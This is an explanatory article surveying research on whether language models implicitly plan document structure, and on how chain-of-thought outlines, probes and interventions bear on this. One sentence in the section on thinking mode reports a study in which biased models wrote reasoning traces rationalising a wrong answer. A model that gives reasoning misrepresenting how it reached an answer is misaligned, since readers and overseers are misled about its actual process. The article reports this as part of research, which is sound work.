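# Do language models plan the structure of a document without being asked, and what does chain-of-thought prompting change?

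## What counts as planning when a model writes one token at a time

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. When asked for an essay, a market report or a chapter of a manual, a current model returns a document with an opening, headings, sections in a sensible order and a conclusion that refers back to them. It writes the document one small unit, or token, at a time and cannot revise what it has written within a single pass. People who write long documents often sketch the structure first. Researchers have not settled whether a language model does something comparable inside the network or reproduces patterns it learned from structured documents in its training data.

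A second question is what chain-of-thought prompting changes. This kind of prompting uses an instruction or worked examples to make the model write intermediate steps before its answer. For a long document, those steps might be an outline. The model reads what it has already written as it continues, so an outline could supply a structure that the network had not prepared by itself. Both questions depend on what "planning" could mean for a machine that chooses one unit of text at a time.

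### The writing loop

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, define a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. In their illustration the model receives "So long and thanks for" and gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To generate text, a program draws one candidate at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The units are really tokens, which are words or parts of words. A 3,000-word report therefore takes more than 3,000 rounds of predicting, drawing and appending. (There are exceptions. Diffusion language models, the subject of *When to Plan, When to Polish* (2026), can revise the whole text as they go. Most models in use write left to right.)

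Within each round, the model turns every token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, typically between a dozen and about a hundred. The list at a given token and layer is a hidden state. At the last token, the final layer's hidden state yields the probabilities for the next one. On the way up, the layers exchange information between tokens through a mechanism named attention, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, an earlier draft of the same textbook, first present in simplified form as a weighted sum:

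$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the representation of token $j$ coming into the layer, $a_i$ is the result for token $i$, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight of $x_j$ in that result. The condition $j \le i$ matters most for planning, because it means that the result for each token can depend only on that token and earlier ones. The hidden states over the prompt therefore depend only on the prompt, not on the reply, and they are available to every later token.

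A hidden state at the end of the prompt could encode the verdict a report will reach before the model writes any of it, and attention could retrieve it 2,000 tokens later. There is direct evidence that hidden states can hold content in this way. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, researchers added a direction representing "lightning" to the hidden states over a user's message. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the word only where its reply had to name an injected thought. The experiments in *Latent Introspection* (2026) placed concepts in a model's stored states and removed the intervention before asking about them. With the best prompting, the model still detected them with up to 84% accuracy. In both cases the experimenters planted a single concept, so neither result establishes whether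 a model stores an outline there on its own.

### Definitions

*What's the Plan* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) calls planning implicit if the plan is represented in the model's hidden states, and explicit if it is represented in text the model has written. A LessWrong post, *axes of planning in llms partial lit review*, calls these "internalized" and "externalized", and uses "implicit" more loosely to mean saving information, or falling back on a familiar structure, because it will probably be useful later. Here, "implicit" and "explicit" have the meanings given in *What's the Plan*.

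For implicit planning, the most exacting definition comes from Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. Take a model that has read an input of $n$ tokens. It plans for a later word or concept $t$ if it has an internal representation of $t$ that meets two conditions:

- The representation causes the model to produce $t$ at position $n + k$, with $k > 1$. This is forward planning.
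- The same representation causes the model to produce a context that licenses $t$, meaning words that prepare a fitting place for it. This is backward planning.

Their simplest example is the unfinished sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which a model should continue with "an accountant". The article "an" is correct only because of the noun that follows it. If a representation of "accountant" is already active at "is" and causes the model to write both words, the model has planned two words ahead.

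By contrast, when a model writes "The capital of Texas is Austin", it may well represent Austin by the time it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. That would meet the first condition. The second almost certainly fails, because the only word in between is "is", which a model can predict without knowing any capitals.

Both conditions are about causes. Hanna and Ameisen insist on this because earlier work often relied on prediction alone, usually with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something, such as a future word, from hidden states. Suppose a model always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict the twentieth number without error even if the model only adds two at each step and does no planning for 38. Probes can also pick up information that a network carries but never uses. In one of Hanna and Ameisen's tests,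 probes predicted fairly well which animal some models would bring into a story, but swapping in hidden states from another prompt seldom produced that prompt's animal.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turn much the same idea into a test procedure. They look for a component of the hidden states that promotes some future word, suppress it early, and let the model continue generating. They count it as planning if the next token changes, at least one token on the way to the future word changes, and the future word no longer appears. If suppression works only at the position just before the word, they classify it as improvising. They label a case "can't say" if the future word already appears in the prompt, since the model may just be attending to that earlier occurrence, or if the intervention turns the output into nonsense.

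The backward condition is strict. A model would fail it if it held a definite ending in its hidden states but wrote an opening that would suit any ending. That strictness seems right for a study of structure, because an ending that doesn't influence the earlier parts can't explain their order.

### How far ahead

A plan's horizon is how far ahead it reaches. Choosing "an" because the next word will be "accountant" is planning at the horizon of a word. The best-known case at the horizon of a line is a rhyming couplet. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed it. The first line ends in "grab it" and the second in "rabbit", and representations of "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, before the second line had begun. The longer horizons are the paragraph (what the next one will be about), the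 section (which points it will make and where it will stop) and the document, where a plan would cover the choice, order and relative length of all the parts.

Evidence that a model plans over a short distance does not show that it plans over a long one. A plan for "accountant" has to last for two tokens and specify one word, while a plan for a document has to last for thousands of tokens and specify several parts and the relations between them. Evidence of planning for a word may not extend even to a line. Hanna and Ameisen found planning for "an" in the larger Qwen3 models, an open family from Alibaba, but little backward planning when the same models completed couplets. Evidence of long-range planning does not show short-range planning either, since a model might hold a rough order of sections and improvise every sentence inside them.

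Results also don't carry over from model to model. In *Planning or Improvisation*, Jacopin (2026) looked for a rhyme plan at the line break in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and found none. Maar and colleagues report implicit planning in open models with 1 billion parameters or more, but they mostly intervened on the last word of the first line instead of the line break.

There is little evidence from hidden states that models plan whole documents. The LessWrong post, which reports experiments on paragraphs, describes them as moderate evidence for planning at the scale of a paragraph and "not really" for anything longer.

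### A 3,000-word report

Suppose a user asks for a 3,000-word report on whether a coastal town should raise its sea wall. The model writes an introduction, a history of floods, a long section on costs, a shorter one on alternatives, a recommendation against raising the wall, and a conclusion. At least three processes could have produced this text, and they differ in what, if anything, about the report was settled before the first token.

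If the model has a plan, its hidden states over the prompt already contain information about this particular report. They might encode a decision to reject the wall as too expensive, which would explain why the cost section comes early and runs long. A plan can be as weak as a leaning towards "too expensive" or as strong as an ordered set of sections with their main points.

A template is a stock order of parts that the model reuses across prompts. The network's weights store it, and the prompt determines which template the model uses. In a policy report, for example, background comes before options and options come before recommendations. A report on school meals would follow the same order. The template sets that order in advance, but not the report's argument.

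A model that improvises step by step has no plan beyond the next few tokens. For example, after the introduction to a report on flooding, it writes a heading about past floods because that is a likely continuation. Once that section is done, costs are a likely next topic. The document comes out orderly because each part makes a reasonable next part likely.

You can't tell from one finished report whether the model planned its structure or just chose each token without a plan. The LessWrong post describes two robots that walk a mile north every day. One is heading for the North Pole and the other has no destination, but their tracks are identical. Seeing a difference between the models takes several reports or access to the hidden states.

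| What to try | If there is a plan | If there is a template | If the model improvises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the same prompt many times | The verdict and the build-up to it recur together | The order of parts recurs, while the verdict can vary | Runs drift apart as their wording diverges |
| Change the topic and keep the genre | The order shifts to suit the new argument | The order stays | The order depends on how each text happens to begin |
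| Alter the hidden state that encodes the verdict, before writing starts | The verdict changes, and so do the sections that prepare for it | The skeleton survives | There is no such state to alter yet |

When the same prompt is run repeatedly, the hidden states over the prompt are the same every time, and only the random draws differ. So if half the runs favour the wall and half oppose it, the model had not committed to a verdict before the first token, though it may have had both as candidates, as Claude had "rabbit" and "habit". Agreement between runs is weaker evidence, since a template or a question with an obvious answer would also produce it.

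The intervention in the last row is the strongest of the three tests because it checks backward planning directly, but the "can't say" problem still applies. If the user's request included the words "end with a recommendation", a hidden state that encodes "recommendation" might only reflect the request. Length raises the same problem. *LARFT* (2026) reports that a probe can read the eventual length of a response from the hidden states at its first token, and treats this as a sign of planning. In the sea-wall case, the prompt contains the number 3,000, so the probe might only be detecting that instruction. Even a correct total would not show how the model divides it among the sections.

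A plan could also form after writing has begun. In the experiments of *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026), planning looked short-term at first and grew stronger as the model's own output accumulated, although the paper leaves open whether this also happens in free text. In the report, the verdict might become fixed partway through the introduction. Once the introduction states that the wall costs too much, or announces the order of the sections, the plan is explicit, even though nobody asked for an outline. A tidy order in the later sections is then no longer evidence of a hidden plan.

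Human writers also differ in when they plan. Lansman, Smith and Weber (1990), in *Using Computer-Generated Protocols to Study Writers' Planning Strategies*, recorded graduate students and technical writers composing reports, and found wide differences in how much of the plan these writers completed before drafting. Earlier researchers had named the extremes "Mozartians", who finish planning first, and "Beethovians", who find out what they want to say as they write.

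### Three writing conditions

Everything so far assumes direct writing, in which the model begins the document right after the prompt, with no requested plan or thinking phase. Given a prompt $c$, the model samples the document $y$ from $P(y \mid c)$, one token at a time. Any plan that exists before the first word must therefore be implicit.

The second condition is writing after a requested plan. The user, or a program acting for the user, asks for an outline and then for the document, in one call or several. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025), a survey, describes this kind of process in two steps, with $z$ for the plan:

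$$z \sim P(z \mid c), \qquad y \sim P(y \mid z, c)$$

With an outline in the context, the model still writes one token at a time, but the document's tokens can attend to the outline's tokens as well as to the prompt. In the book-writing system of *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026), later stages of the text do attend to the written plans.

In the third condition, thinking mode, the model has been trained to write a reasoning trace before it answers, even when the prompt doesn't ask for one. For a long document, the trace may contain an outline, or only a remark about tone or some facts to include. A user who makes a plain request and receives a well-ordered report may not know that the model wrote an outline first.

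Experiments on implicit planning therefore have to control for the reasoning trace, and Hanna and Ameisen switched off the thinking phase of the Qwen3 models before testing them. Hidden planning remains a question even when the model writes out a plan, because it writes the outline one token at a time too, and the outline may itself be a template. A trace can even follow from a decision the model has already made. In 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues, models that the experimenters had biased towards a wrong answer often wrote reasoning that justified it. Maar and colleagues interpret the answer as an implicit plan and think the model composed the written steps to lead up to it.

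## What training on the next token does and does not reward

Language models get most of their training by predicting the next token of text that people wrote. This objective does not explicitly reward planning, but it can still train a model to prepare for tokens beyond the next one, because the training signal from a late token also changes what the model computes at earlier tokens.

### How later tokens shape earlier hidden states

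During training, the model predicts each token in a text from the ones before it. The loss at a position is high if the model gave the true next token a low probability, and the total loss is the sum over all positions. The training algorithm then computes the gradient, which measures how the total loss changes with each weight, and uses it to adjust the weights slightly to lower that total.

The prediction of token 500 draws on the hidden states at earlier tokens through attention. If a different hidden state at token 20 would have made token 500 easier to predict, the gradient includes a push towards that different state. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write this out by pretending that the model has its own copy of the weights, $\theta_i$, at each position $i$ of a text with $n$ positions. With $\ell_j$ for the loss at position $j$,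 the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

The terms with $j = i$ improve the prediction at the current position. Those with $j > i$ improve later predictions by changing what the model computes at position $i$. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) describes the same split in the role of each hidden state, which helps to predict the next token and supplies information that every later position can read.

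The formula doesn't require $j$ to be close to $i$, so in principle the conclusion of a long report can train the hidden states over its first paragraph. How much this happens in practice has to be measured.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Wu and colleagues offer two explanations for why hidden states contain information about later tokens. The first is pre-caching, in which the model computes something that is useless at the current position because it will be useful at later ones. The second is the breadcrumbs hypothesis, in which whatever best predicts the next token is also useful later, so the model prepares for later tokens without any training pressure to do so.

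Suppose the model's hidden states over the introduction of the sea-wall report encode "too expensive" because this helps predict the introduction's own words. If the model later uses that information to write the recommendation, it is using a breadcrumb. The model is pre-caching if those hidden states also encode cost figures that don't help predict the introduction.

To tell the two apart, Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models by deleting the gradient terms with $j > i$. A myopic model can still attend to earlier hidden states, but training never adjusts those states to help predict later tokens. The difference in loss between a myopic model and an ordinary one, called the myopia gap, measures how much pre-caching helps.

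Their main artificial task makes pre-caching useful. A small two-layer transformer reads a sequence of random numbers. At each position it usually has to output the current number $x$, but with probability $p$ it must instead output the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers. Ten sines are too many for this network to compute at once. It is much easier to compute one sine at each position, store it, and add up the stored values when the sum is required, even though the current number's sine never helps with the current output.

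The ordinary models learned to pre-cache the sine, and probes could read it from the first layer. These models had a normalised error between 0.003 and 0.096, depending on $p$. The myopic models' error was between 0.97 and 1.26, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. Pre-caching appeared even at $p = 0.01$, where a stored sine has about a 90% chance of never being used.

Wu and colleagues got a different result on real text when they trained 124-million-parameter models with GPT-2's architecture on passages from a question-answering dataset. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28 and the myopic one 3.40, while a model with no access to earlier positions reached 5.33. Access to earlier positions therefore lowered the ordinary model's loss by 2.05, and the myopic model got 94% of that benefit from breadcrumbs alone, so pre-caching adds little at this size.

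Preparing for later tokens seems to matter more in larger models. In the Pythia family (14 million to 2.8 billion parameters), the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size from 70 million parameters upwards. Wu and colleagues read this as larger models "planning for the future". I'd give this less weight as evidence about documents, because every training sequence in both experiments was only 64 tokens long, about fifty words. The Pythia models had also already gone through ordinary training before the myopic training began.

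A small myopia gap would not rule out planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense either. A model predicts "an" better if it already represents "accountant", so the ordinary loss at "an" rewards that representation, even under myopic training. The same can hold for a document. An author who will reject the sea wall writes a different introduction from one who will support it, so a model predicts the introduction better if it infers the likely verdict. Next-token training can therefore reward backward planning directly, and pre-caching is necessary only for information that doesn't affect the text until later.

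A third way a seemingly useless feature can arise is through weight sharing: a model applies the same weights at every position, so a computation that helps at some positions also runs at others where it doesn't help. A feature with no immediate use therefore does not necessarily arise because it helps predict later tokens. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) separates the effect of weight sharing from pre-caching by training models with one set of weights before a chosen position and another after it.

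### The shortcut argument

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that next-token training can prevent a model from learning to plan. They focus on whether training finds a good next-token predictor, a question that the familiar arguments for and against next-token prediction leave open. Defenders point out that any distribution over texts factors into next-token probabilities, so a perfect next-token predictor could write whatever a planner could. Critics reply that errors compound. With a 1% chance of error at each token, a 200-token answer has a more than 86% chance of containing an error.

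Bachmann and Nagarajan are concerned about teacher forcing, the standard practice of showing the model the correct earlier tokens while it learns to predict the next one. If the next token is easy to infer from those tokens, the model can learn that shortcut instead of learning to plan. They call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

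Their test case is a star-shaped graph, in which several arms of equal length run outwards from a central node. The model must write the path from the centre to the end of one arm. Here is a small example with three arms. The prompt lists the links in random order:

8→5, 7→3, 4→9, 6→0, 7→1, 9→2, 1→8, 3→6, 7→4

The start is 7 and the goal is 5, so the correct path is 7, 1, 8, 5. Under teacher forcing, the model faces three predictions:

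| Correct tokens shown | Token to predict | Easiest method |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | Trace back from the goal: 8 leads to 5, 1 leads to 8, 7 leads to 1 |
| 7, 1 | 8 | Find the link that starts with 1 |
| 7, 1, 8 | 5 | Find the link that starts with 8 |

Only the choice of 1 requires looking ahead. The model soon learns to predict the other tokens by looking up single links, and after that only one token per example provides a training signal for tracing backwards. Partial progress isn't rewarded, because a trace with one wrong step predicts that token no better than a guess. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that finding the whole procedure this way can take a search that grows exponentially with the length of the arm.

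The experimenters trained two transformers and Mamba, which has a different architecture, on 200,000 graphs of each type. All three models were about as accurate as guessing, at roughly 49% on graphs with two arms and 20% on graphs with five. When given a random first node, the models nearly always followed its arm to the end, whether or not it was the right arm, as they would if they had learned the shortcut. The exception was graphs with twenty arms, which the models could not learn even on the training data. Training on the reversed path, which removes the hard first choice, brought accuracy close to 100% on most graphs.

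Hiding the correct earlier tokens during training also helped in some cases. With this "teacherless" training, GPT-2 Large solved four of six types of graph almost perfectly, and it learned the nodes nearest the goal first. The models trained from scratch mostly failed.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that stories could pose the same problem. In their example, Bob turns against his friend Alex and later reveals that he is a double agent. Given the betrayal and the confession, a model can easily predict the resolution, so it may never learn that the author invented the betrayal with the resolution in mind. If so, its own stories would contain arbitrary twists with contrived explanations. This is a conjecture, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text generation.

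Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, disputes both the diagnosis and the conjecture. Either of two small changes to the training data made the star task learnable with ordinary teacher forcing: mixing arms of different lengths, or letting the goal fall anywhere along an arm instead of always at the end. Both changes leave the shortcut available, but they add easier versions of the same problem, from which the model can build up the full procedure.

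Another of Frydenlund's experiments had models start by listing the first and last node of every arm. The models learned to list the right nodes but usually failed to pair them, even though pairing only requires following links. Tracing an arm seems to be the hard part, and it involves no choice between alternatives, so the task may be a poor test of planning. However, Frydenlund's remedies worked only on small graphs, and Frydenlund warns against treating such tasks as stand-ins for search problems in natural data.

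### Short horizons in grammar, long ones in path-finding

If lookahead depends on what a task requires, the same kind of model should look further ahead in some tasks than in others. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, tested this with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(Z_A; Z_B) = H(Z_B) - H(Z_B \mid Z_A)$$

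$H(Z_B)$ is the uncertainty, or entropy, of $Z_B$, and $H(Z_B \mid Z_A)$ is the uncertainty that remains when $Z_A$ is known. The difference is zero if $Z_A$ and $Z_B$ are independent. Hidden states are too large and varied for this calculation, so Ustaomeroglu and colleagues first used a separate network to compress each set of them into one of a limited number of codes. $Z_A$ is the code for the hidden states over the prompt, from all layers below the last, and $Z_B$ is the code for the final hidden state from which the model chooses a particular later token. They estimated the probabilities by counting how often the codes occurred together.

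One task was to continue sentences in an artificial language with fixed grammar rules. The prompt's hidden states were most informative about the next token, and the mutual information had dropped to about a fifth of that level by ten tokens later. The other task was to find a path of four or six nodes through a graph, and here the mutual information did not decline steadily. In the four-node version, the prompt's states were more informative about the second intermediate node than about the first, as one would expect if the model worked backwards from the goal.

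The difference makes sense because local rules largely determine each token in the grammar, and the beginning of a sentence leaves many endings open, so a model gains little by choosing a distant token early. In path-finding, by contrast, the prompt fully determines the answer, and the first node is correct only if the rest of the path reaches the goal.

Each graph had two correct paths and a decoy, which made it possible to test whether the models considered alternatives. When a model trained with ordinary teacher forcing solved a problem with shorter paths, its hidden states over the prompt contained 7.6 times as much information about the correct path it did not write as about the decoy. On the longer paths, the ratio was 1.45. The model solved 92% of the short problems and 60% of the long ones. Teacher forcing therefore does not always prevent lookahead, although these graphs were not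 stars with arms of equal length.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues do not treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning, and they compare values only within a task. The graph in the prompt influences both the early hidden states and the later choices, so the two could be related even if the model worked out each node only when it reached it. Ruling this out would require interventions. On web text, they examined which earlier computations were most informative about the next token, rather than measuring a planning horizon in the same way. These computations were mainly in the last layers and the most recent sixteen tokens.

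Training models to predict several tokens at once, a possible way to correct any short-sightedness caused by next-token training, made no consistent difference in these experiments. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) also found no consistent gains from adding such objectives, although training a model to predict its own next hidden state did improve generalisation.

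### How many steps a model can work out unaided

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) returned to star graphs to measure how many steps of lookahead a model can discover. They asked the model only for the first node on the correct arm, so there were no later tokens to learn by shortcut. A problem's depth is the number of links from the start to the goal, which is three in the example above. They trained each model at a single depth, without easier problems to build on, and did not let it write out any steps.

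| Model | Greatest depth with above-chance results | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters | 3 | Trained from scratch |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 3 | Fine-tuned |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 4 | Fine-tuned |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 4 | Fine-tuned |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion | 5 | Fine-tuned |
| GPT-4o | 5 | Fine-tuned |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | Solved examples in the prompt |

The small transformer's success at depth three is consistent with Bachmann and Nagarajan's results, since their shortest arms had a depth of four. Scale helped much more with the number of arms than with depth. With ten arms at depth three, the small transformer failed and the 7-billion-parameter model had perfect accuracy.

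A model's accuracy dropped sharply past its limit. In training, models first learned to name any node next to the start, which is no better than guessing. They then either jumped to near-perfect accuracy or stayed at chance. When the small transformer stayed at chance, it had only memorised its training graphs. Adding layers, attention heads or width did not raise the small transformer's limit.

The fine-tuned models could carry out more steps than they could discover through training. Those trained at depth five did better than chance at depths of up to eight, but no model trained directly at depth six, seven or eight did better than chance. Many of the models' errors at these greater depths were nodes on the correct arm but too far along it, as if the backward trace had stopped early. These made up 95% of the errors for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5.

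The main obstacle therefore seems to be discovering the procedure when the only feedback is whether one final token is right. Xu and colleagues cite work by Saparov and colleagues in which small transformers trained on a mixture of depths managed at least fifteen steps. This result supports Frydenlund's explanation. Writing the steps out also removes the limit, at least up to the twenty steps that Xu and colleagues tried.

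The exact ceilings for the commercial models are less certain. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on only 100 examples per configuration. They could not fine-tune GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, and ran it with its reasoning switched off. More data or newer models might raise the ceilings.

### From graphs to prose

On artificial tasks, next-token training can produce lookahead, but it can also fail to when the model has to learn a long procedure from predicting a single token. Applying either result to essays requires some care.

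A depth of seven means seven inferences, each depending on the one before, rather than seven tokens or paragraphs. A model might need only two steps to go from a town's budget to "too expensive" and then to "recommend against", and could retrieve that recommendation thousands of tokens later. A detective story whose clues all depend on the culprit might need many more. The ceiling also applies to what the model works out before it writes anything. Once it is writing, each sentence becomes input for the next, so it need not work out the whole document in advance.

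Failing to plan also raises a model's loss less on prose than on a star graph. Only one first node in the graph leads to the goal, while a report on the sea wall could reasonably open with past floods, costs or the views of residents, and the later sections could adapt to any of these. A model that doesn't plan can still lower its loss by learning the usual template for a policy report.

Other differences make planning more likely in natural text. The words of an introduction contain many clues about what will follow, whereas node numbers in the graphs have no meaning beyond their links. Natural text also mixes short and long dependencies, so it resembles the mixed training that succeeded more than the fixed-depth training that failed.

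One experiment gives a rough idea of how much looking ahead helps a model predict real prose. Mai, Cornille and Moens (2024), in *Learning to Plan Long-Term for Language Modeling*, attached a separate planner to the small version of GPT-2 and trained the system on Wikipedia articles. The planner predicted what kind of sentence would come next, and the language model used that prediction when generating text. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 26.67 without useful plans, 25.56 with plans for one sentence ahead, 25.35 for five sentences and 25.32 for ten. Most of the improvement came from planning the next sentence, and planning beyond the fifth added almost nothing.

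Mai and colleagues attribute the small gain at ten sentences to the uncertainty of distant text, and a better planner or a larger model might gain more. But the order of sections directly affects relatively few tokens, such as those in headings and opening sentences, so a model can predict most of an article well without knowing its outline. Reinforcement learning, which often follows next-token training, can score a whole response at once and so puts more direct pressure on a model to plan.

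## Reading future text from a model's hidden states

Next-token training can reward a model for preparing text that it will write later. To test whether trained models do this, researchers try to predict later text from a model's earlier hidden states. They can often predict a token or two ahead, and sometimes the subject of the next paragraph. They can also estimate the length of a whole reply. These results are limited evidence of planning, because a hidden state can contain information that has no effect on what the model writes.

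### How a probe works

The usual tool is a probe. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model has settled on a verdict before it starts a policy report. The researcher gives the model a thousand requests for such reports, saves the hidden state at the last token of each request, lets the model write, and labels each finished report "for" or "against". A probe then learns to predict the label from the saved hidden state, while the model's own weights stay fixed. What counts is its accuracy on requests outside its training set. With $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the response and $g(y)$ for the property of interest, the probe $h_\theta$ should satisfy

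$$h_\theta(H_x^{\ell}) \approx g(y)$$

where $H_x^{\ell}$ is the hidden state over the prompt at layer $\ell$.

The simplest probes are linear. They multiply each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and add up the results. A small neural network can pick up subtler patterns, but it may also compute the answer itself from other information in the hidden state. As a check, researchers can train a second probe on shuffled labels. If it scores nearly as well, the first probe has learned little beyond the typical range of labels.

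A probe's accuracy also has to be compared with a baseline. If 80% of the reports oppose the proposal, a program that always answers "against" is right 80% of the time. A tougher baseline is a predictor that sees only the words of the prompt. Anything a probe finds before the first token could in principle come from the prompt's text, so the probe may be guessing the verdict from the topic when the model hasn't yet worked it out.

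### A few tokens ahead

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to predict tokens two or more positions ahead from a single hidden state of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. At some layers, their predictions matched the model's output more than 48% of the time. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) applies the method to the choice between "a" and "an". Late-layer hidden states just before the article predicted the word after it with about 90% top-five agreement. This was far better than for random tokens at the same distance, and it fits the "accountant" example.

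Most words don't constrain earlier ones in this way. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had three models continue 1,200 passages from a large collection of general text. They trained a separate linear probe for each layer and each distance, and compared the probes with a baseline based only on how often each token occurs. The probes became less accurate with distance, and at eight tokens ahead they did no better than the baseline at any layer of any model.

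In rhyming couplets, the same kind of probe did far better on a rhyme word that came eight tokens later on average, so distance alone doesn't explain the failure. Models seem to represent distant tokens mainly when the task determines them, as in the grammar and path-finding tasks of Ustaomeroglu and colleagues.

Predicting exact tokens in general text is also a strict test of whether a model plans structure. A model whose next planned topic is costs could open the passage with "The main obstacle is money" or "Building the wall would take nine years of the town's budget". A probe that must predict the eighth token would fail on both, even if the hidden state clearly encoded the topic.

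### The next paragraph

In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to recover what a paragraph is about rather than its exact tokens. They had Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, write up to a million texts, and saved its hidden states at the paragraph breaks, which are the last it computes before a new paragraph begins.

One method for decoding the hidden states copied them from a paragraph break into a fresh run of the same model, with an otherwise blank prompt, and let the model write up to 128 tokens. Any resemblance to the real next paragraph beyond chance must come from the copied states. A second method trained a linear map to predict a numerical summary of the next paragraph from the hidden states. A separate program, SONAR, produced the summaries for training and turned the predicted ones back into text.

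For comparison, the researchers also gave the model only the first few tokens of the real paragraph. The table shows how similar in meaning each reconstruction was to the real paragraph, on a scale where identical texts score 1.

| Basis of the reconstruction | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Blank prompt | 0.20 |
| Hidden states copied into a fresh run | 0.43 |
| First five tokens of the real paragraph | 0.50 |
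| Linear map from the hidden states | 0.55 |
| All of the preceding text | 0.82 |

The hidden states at the break revealed about as much about the whole paragraph as its first five tokens would. This comparison doesn't measure how many tokens the model had planned.

A language model then judged how closely the reconstructions matched the original paragraphs. Texts from the linear map were in a related subject area or closer 76% of the time, compared with 51% for a model that had seen the first ten tokens and 43% for the copied states. But only 15% of the texts from copied states and 3% of those from the linear map shared details with the original, including some supporting facts, compared with 79% when the model rewrote the paragraph with all the preceding text available.

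One example is a paragraph about a 2015 poetry conference in Toronto. The linear map produced text about a 2019 poetry conference in Cologne. The copied states produced a conference report with placeholders such as "[Year]" and "[Location]" instead of facts, which looks more like a template than a plan for the Toronto paragraph.

The subject scores may also overstate how far the model plans ahead. In an article about migraines, the next paragraph is usually about migraines too. A hidden state that recorded only the topic so far would therefore score well on subject, and the blank-prompt baseline doesn't correct for this because it has no information about the article. A predictor given the previous paragraphs but no hidden states would have been a better control.

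To find out which layers carry information about the next paragraph, Pochinkov and colleagues asked a model for one paragraph on cleaning a house and a second on either kidney disease or monster trucks. They then combined the hidden states at the paragraph break from the two versions, taking the lower layers from one and the upper layers from the other. Swapping the first 25 of the model's 42 layers made little difference to the topic of the second paragraph. Layers 25 to 35, roughly 60% to 80% of the way up, made the most difference. But the prompt names the topics of both paragraphs, so these layers may be retrieving an instruction, and the experiment can't show that the model chose the topic itself.

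In Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, the researchers decoded the hidden states at each token around the paragraph break for 20 pairs of topics. Similarity to the second topic averaged 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. They describe the model as "relatively myopic" because it seems to start representing the next paragraph's topic only when it reaches the break.

That reading is plausible, but the method decodes one token at a time, so the next topic could remain in the hidden states over the prompt until attention retrieves it at the break. Another of their tests gives this some support. When they inserted a paragraph break five tokens early, the similarity at that point was already 0.45, although the effect varied a good deal. The information was apparently available before the model would normally have used it.

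### Properties of a whole response

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, looked much further ahead. They probed the hidden states over the prompt, before the model generated any of its reply, for six properties of the reply that its first token alone would not reveal.

| Property | What the prompt asked for |
|---|---|
| Length in tokens | A reply to an ordinary request |
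| Number of reasoning steps | A numbered solution to a maths problem |
| Choice of animal | One sentence that brings a new animal into a story |
| Multiple-choice answer | A short explanation, then a choice |
| Whether the answer is correct | An analysis of a hard question, then a choice |
| Whether the model's stance on a claim matches the facts | A discussion, then agreement or disagreement |

The researchers tested Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B. They used two versions of each model, a base version trained only to predict the next token and a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. Each model always generated its most probable next token, so each prompt had a single response to predict. The probes were small neural networks, and the researchers selected the layer and probe size that worked best.

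Predicted lengths and step counts correlated closely with the real ones in the fine-tuned models, and positively but more weakly in the base models. On the other four properties, probes did better than chance on both versions. Dong and colleagues conclude that models learn to plan content in their original training but need fine-tuning to plan structure.

However, the comparison isn't quite even, because the fine-tuned models received bare instructions while most of the base models' prompts included worked examples of the task. A base model's response length might depend partly on those examples, which are the same for every prompt and so can't help a probe distinguish one response from another. Base models also don't tend to answer a given kind of request at a given length, and a probe can use such a tendency to predict length whether or not it amounts to a plan.

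Probes trained on one dataset still worked on another for the same task, though less accurately. Results improved with model size within a family, but not across families. Length and step count were easiest to predict from the middle layers, and the animal and the multiple-choice answer from later ones.

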